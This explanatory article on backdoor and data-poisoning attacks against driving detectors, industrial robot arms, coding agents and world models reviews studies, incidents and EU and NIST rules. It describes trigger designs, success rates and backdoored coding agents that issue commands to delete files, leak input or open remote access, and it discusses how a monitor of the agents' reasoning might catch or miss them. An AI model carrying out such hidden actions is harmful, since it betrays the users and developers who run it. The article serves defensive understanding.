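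In their scenario, the attacker contributes data to a company that collects it from drivers, then parks a car bearing the trigger on the road. An approaching vehicle doesn't detect the parked car and hits it, perhaps so the attacker can commit insurance fraud. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on a public data set, and the researchers also report a high success rate on a physical LiDAR testbed. Accuracy on clean data fell by less than 10%, which they present as small. A drop close to 10% would worry most carmakers, although a company with no clean version of the model to compare might blame its data.

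A 90% success rate may not be enough to cause a crash. Suppose the LiDAR scans ten times a second, the car has three seconds to react, and the detector has an independent 10% chance of finding the parked car in each scan. It would find the parked car about three times in 30 scans, and at least once 96% of the time. A car that braked after a single detection would probably stop. But as with the camera alarm, false detections give designers a reason to require several detections close together before the car brakes. Radar or a separate camera model could also detect the parked car, unless the attacker had compromised those too.

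*Camouflage Backdoor Attack against Pedestrian Detection* (2023) covers the more alarming case of a pedestrian hidden from the detector. It poisoned 5% of the training images for four detectors, using a white patch over 1% of each pedestrian's box as the trigger. The pedestrian with the patch appears only when the training program shrinks the image, so someone checking the full-size pictures against their annotations would see nothing wrong. The trigger was digital, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a patch on a coat would work in the street.

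Both studies predate 2025 and measure a detector's output, not how often a complete car, with its other sensors and braking rules, would hit something. They show why accidental triggers matter more in driving than in most applications. A backdoor that responds to cardboard boxes could hurt someone years after the attacker has lost interest, because cardboard boxes end up on roads by accident.

### A robot arm on a production line

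Industrial robots have had safety limits for decades, but those limits mostly concern how the arm moves. A controller can reject a movement that is too fast or presses too hard, but a gentle, accurate movement that puts a battery in backwards would be within those limits.

In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor attack on two commercial robotic arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. The model controlling each arm learned from recordings of a person operating it. The researchers altered five recordings, a tenth of the total, so that the arm would drop an object while lifting it if a certain everyday item, the trigger, was in the work area. They ran each task ten times with the trigger and ten times without.

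| Task | Arm | Normal task completed without the trigger | Attack succeeded with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting screws by colour | FANUC | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sorting screws by colour | xArm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Putting parts in a tray | FANUC | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Putting parts in a tray | xArm | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few for precise estimates. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%, at the 95% confidence level. The paper also says that the attack doesn't degrade normal performance, but it gives no results for an arm trained on clean recordings to compare with the 8 out of 10. The experiment does show that the attack works on real machines with very few altered recordings, and that the arm can physically carry out the bad movements.

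A backdoor that makes a robot arm drop a screw is a nuisance, but the same behaviour in an arm that handles glass vials of a toxic chemical could injure someone. A battery inserted backwards might start a fire after the product has left the factory. End-of-line inspection would catch many wrong placements, so a factory that already inspects every item has an independent check on the arm, even though it didn't introduce inspection to guard against backdoors.

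Further training on clean recordings hardly helped. The attack still worked in three or four of five runs, and the arm never completed its task with the trigger present. A filter that blanked out suspicious objects away from the workpiece did much better, and the arm completed its task in all five runs. The researchers also counted one successful attack with the filter on, which is hard to reconcile with five completed tasks. The filter reduced output from 32 to 29 cycles in ten minutes on a small computer of the kind a factory might install beside the arm. The researchers call this slowdown negligible, but a 9% loss might matter to a plant manager, if it is more than chance. The filter would also miss a trigger on the workpiece.

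### Coding agents

A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer, so a backdoor in its model can do anything the agent has permission to do. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested such backdoors in two open models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. When the trigger appeared in something the agent read, such as a project file, the model was meant to issue a harmful command alongside or instead of its normal work. The commands were designed to delete the user's files, leak the commands the user typed, or open the computer to remote control. The study shares three authors with Minnich and colleagues' November 2026 warning about hijacked coding agents.

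On tasks like those in the training data, the stronger versions of the attack worked 86–100% of the time. Success on five unfamiliar open-source projects depended heavily on the amount of poison:

| Poisoned share of the training examples | Success on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|
| about 8% or less | 0% |
| about 17% | 33–63% |
| 25% | 84–95% |

(The paper gives the amount as 10%, 25% and 50% of the clean examples.) The 8% figure is roughly 240 poisoned examples and the 17% figure is 600, so the attack needed about as many as SilentCall's hidden tool calls did. Few outsiders could slip that many into a developer's fine-tuning data, so the realistic attacker is someone who trains the model and publishes it.

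Users might well choose a poisoned model. After some additional training to repair the damage from the poisoning, the smaller model scored 35.6% on a test of command-line tasks, compared with 31.0% for the original, and 40.9% on a test of real software bugs, compared with 42.9%. The larger model remained about four points below its original on the first test and seven below on the second. It caught up only when runs that exceeded the time limit were excluded, though a user waiting for an answer would probably count those runs as failures.

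The attacker doesn't need to know exactly which software the victim will use. With the agent program used in training, the backdoor worked 97% of the time in the smaller model and 91% in the larger. With a second program it worked 74% and 77% of the time, and with a third 37% and 63%. The backdoor almost never activated without its trigger.

The backdoor worked on unfamiliar projects only if the model had learned to mention the trigger and the hidden action in its written reasoning. Otherwise, its success rate there was 1% or less. A program that compares the reasoning with the user's request might therefore catch this kind of backdoor, at least in models of this size. Syros and colleagues suspect that the backdoor could work in larger models without these mentions.

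An attacker may not have to deliver the trigger, because the victim can supply it by doing their normal work. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that repair security flaws in ordinary projects but add one extra line when they recognise the Linux kernel's source code. In this demonstration, the line only prints a message. The models recognise the kernel from its file names and coding style, so a filter has no secret word to block.

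The harm a backdoored coding agent can do also depends on the user's settings. An agent confined to a disposable copy of the project, with no passwords or internet connection, can ruin an afternoon's work, while the same agent on a laptop that holds the keys to a company's servers can cause a serious breach. Asking the user to approve each command adds a check, but many people stop reading the requests after a few hundred harmless ones. Even a confined agent can write a vulnerability into code that somebody later installs elsewhere, so the project also needs an independent review.

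### One model, many victims

A camera backdoor usually requires someone to take the trigger to each site, but a backdoor in a coding model can reach many victims at once because a popular software package can contain the trigger. If 10,000 developers used a backdoored model, 1% of them opened the package, and the attack worked 40% of the time, the attacker would compromise about 40 computers.

Sharing can also happen further back in the supply chain, where the victims are harder to identify. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, attacked world models, which predict what will happen after each possible action. Developers of robots and other controllers can download such a model and use its predictions to train or run their own controller. The poisoned model treats any scene containing the trigger as one particular situation, and predicts that every action except the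 attacker's choice leads to a bad outcome. The developer's own training then teaches the controller to choose that action, even though the developer uses only clean data and never sees the trigger.

In the strongest settings, the trigger controlled the action at every step where it was present. The attack doesn't depend on what the user wants the controller to achieve, so one poisoned model could affect users with different goals. It does depend on how the controller uses the model's predictions, and the researchers had to design separate attacks for two common methods. Success at the normal task fell to as little as 75% of its usual level, but a user would notice the drop only by comparing the model with a clean one. The researchers ran all their experiments in simulation and didn't test physical triggers.

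Popularity helps defenders in one way, because a model with a million users gets far more scrutiny than one sold to a single warehouse. A backdoor triggered often and in many places also gives investigators more incidents to connect, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden would use it sparingly, which limits the harm.

### Has anyone done it?

Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild, but cautioned that this did not guarantee safety. A search for later cases found several attacks on AI tools, but no confirmed use of a trained-in backdoor against a real victim. Microsoft said in November that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus, its method of editing a few neurons.

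Reports of "backdoored AI" often describe something else, such as model files containing ordinary malicious code that attackers have uploaded to public repositories. Reese and colleagues consider these files a real and current threat, but point out that they contain no hidden trigger.

Two incidents from 2026 are easy to confuse with model backdoors. In June, according to the security company StepSecurity, an attacker used a compromised account to add configuration files to one of Microsoft's public code projects. The files ran the attacker's code as soon as a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool or a code editor. Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in under two minutes. In October, Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analysed a code editor extension that used the name of Anthropic's coding agent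 and installed an ordinary software backdoor on the computer. Nobody tampered with a model in either case, so even a perfect scanner for model weights would have missed both.

### Easier routes, or attacks nobody notices?

The lack of known cases has two plausible explanations, the first being that attackers don't bother. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, argue that people who attack machine learning systems in practice mostly use simple tricks, and seldom the mathematical optimisation common in academic papers. Among phishing pages that a commercial detector had trouble with, they found changes such as cropped or blurred logos. Their evidence mainly concerns inputs that fool an untampered model, but the argument applies at least as strongly to backdoors, which require access before the attack as well as during it. The two incidents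 from 2026 fit this explanation, since an attacker who can make a developer's computer run code when a folder opens gains little from spending weeks on a poisoned model.

The other explanation is that backdoors exist and nobody has recognised them. Dave Banerjee, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, writes that poisoned examples can compromise a model while "leaving no obvious fingerprints". If a security camera raised no alarm during a burglary, its owner would probably blame bad light or a poor detector. A developer whose agent deleted a folder would assume it had made an ordinary error, and would usually be right. Few investigators would think to test the model for a trigger, and those who did would have difficulty finding one.

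We would expect an absence of reports under either explanation, so it can't settle this. Scans of public models are somewhat more informative. Suppose a scanner detects 60% of backdoors and its results are independent. If it checked 20 backdoored models on a platform, the chance of missing all of them would be about 1 in 90 million (0.4^20). The chance of missing a single backdoored model would be 40%, or 100% if the model were sold privately to one customer and never scanned. TrojAI's finding of no coordinated attack is therefore decent evidence against a crude, widespread campaign, but very weak evidence against a careful attack on one target.

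The first explanation probably accounts for most of the silence. Criminals tend to reuse what works, which at present means stolen passwords and malicious software. But this explanation is weakest for the most important targets. An intelligence service that wants access to a well-defended site for years may find that these easier methods fail, and would value one that leaves no malicious code behind. Planting a backdoor is also getting easier. In 2023, it took a specialist to plant one in a finished model, but the AI agents in Dabholkar and colleagues' experiments did it for $10 to $29 a model. Reese and colleagues also expect the incentives to grow as AI spreads into infrastructure and consumer products.

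An owner can act without resolving the dispute. A badge reader at the unattended door or a confined workspace for a coding agent also protects against ordinary errors, prompt injection and stolen passwords, so it is worth having even if P is tiny. An expensive scan of the photo album's model would be hard to justify under either explanation.

### What the EU AI Act and NIST ask for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main security duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses, such as identifying people remotely by their faces or controlling critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It also requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components, the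 two main ways backdoors get into models.

Other articles affect what happens after the model gives a wrong answer. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them, and the systems must keep logs. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This is the same kind of independent check that reduced the door's 98% to 4.9%. It protects against false matches but doesn't help when the camera fails to match a wanted person.

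The Act sorts systems by purpose, so its categories don't always match how much harm a backdoor could do. A system that only checks whether people are who they claim to be is not on the list of high-risk biometric uses, even if it controls an unattended door. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle-approval rules. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can run commands. The Act's cybersecurity duties for the most powerful general-purpose models would not apply to small ones like those in the *Kerkoporta* experiments.

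Enforcement also has gaps. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, which is little help if the provider planted the backdoor. No test exists that can prove a model is clean, so the Act requires appropriate measures instead. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

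In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. In its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), NIST recommends that organisations evaluate and document a system's security, manage the risks of third-party data and models, and keep monitoring any pre-trained model they build on. It also recommends having a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly and a plan in case a supplier's high-risk component fails. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks describes the available defences against poisoning and their weaknesses, but does not prescribe a sufficient set of defences.

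For critical systems, Reese and colleagues go further than either. They recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team to attack their own models before deployment, or have an outside body certify them. To be of much use, a certifier would have to examine the whole installation, because the same model file could be acceptable in a photo album but unsafe in a system that unlocks a door.
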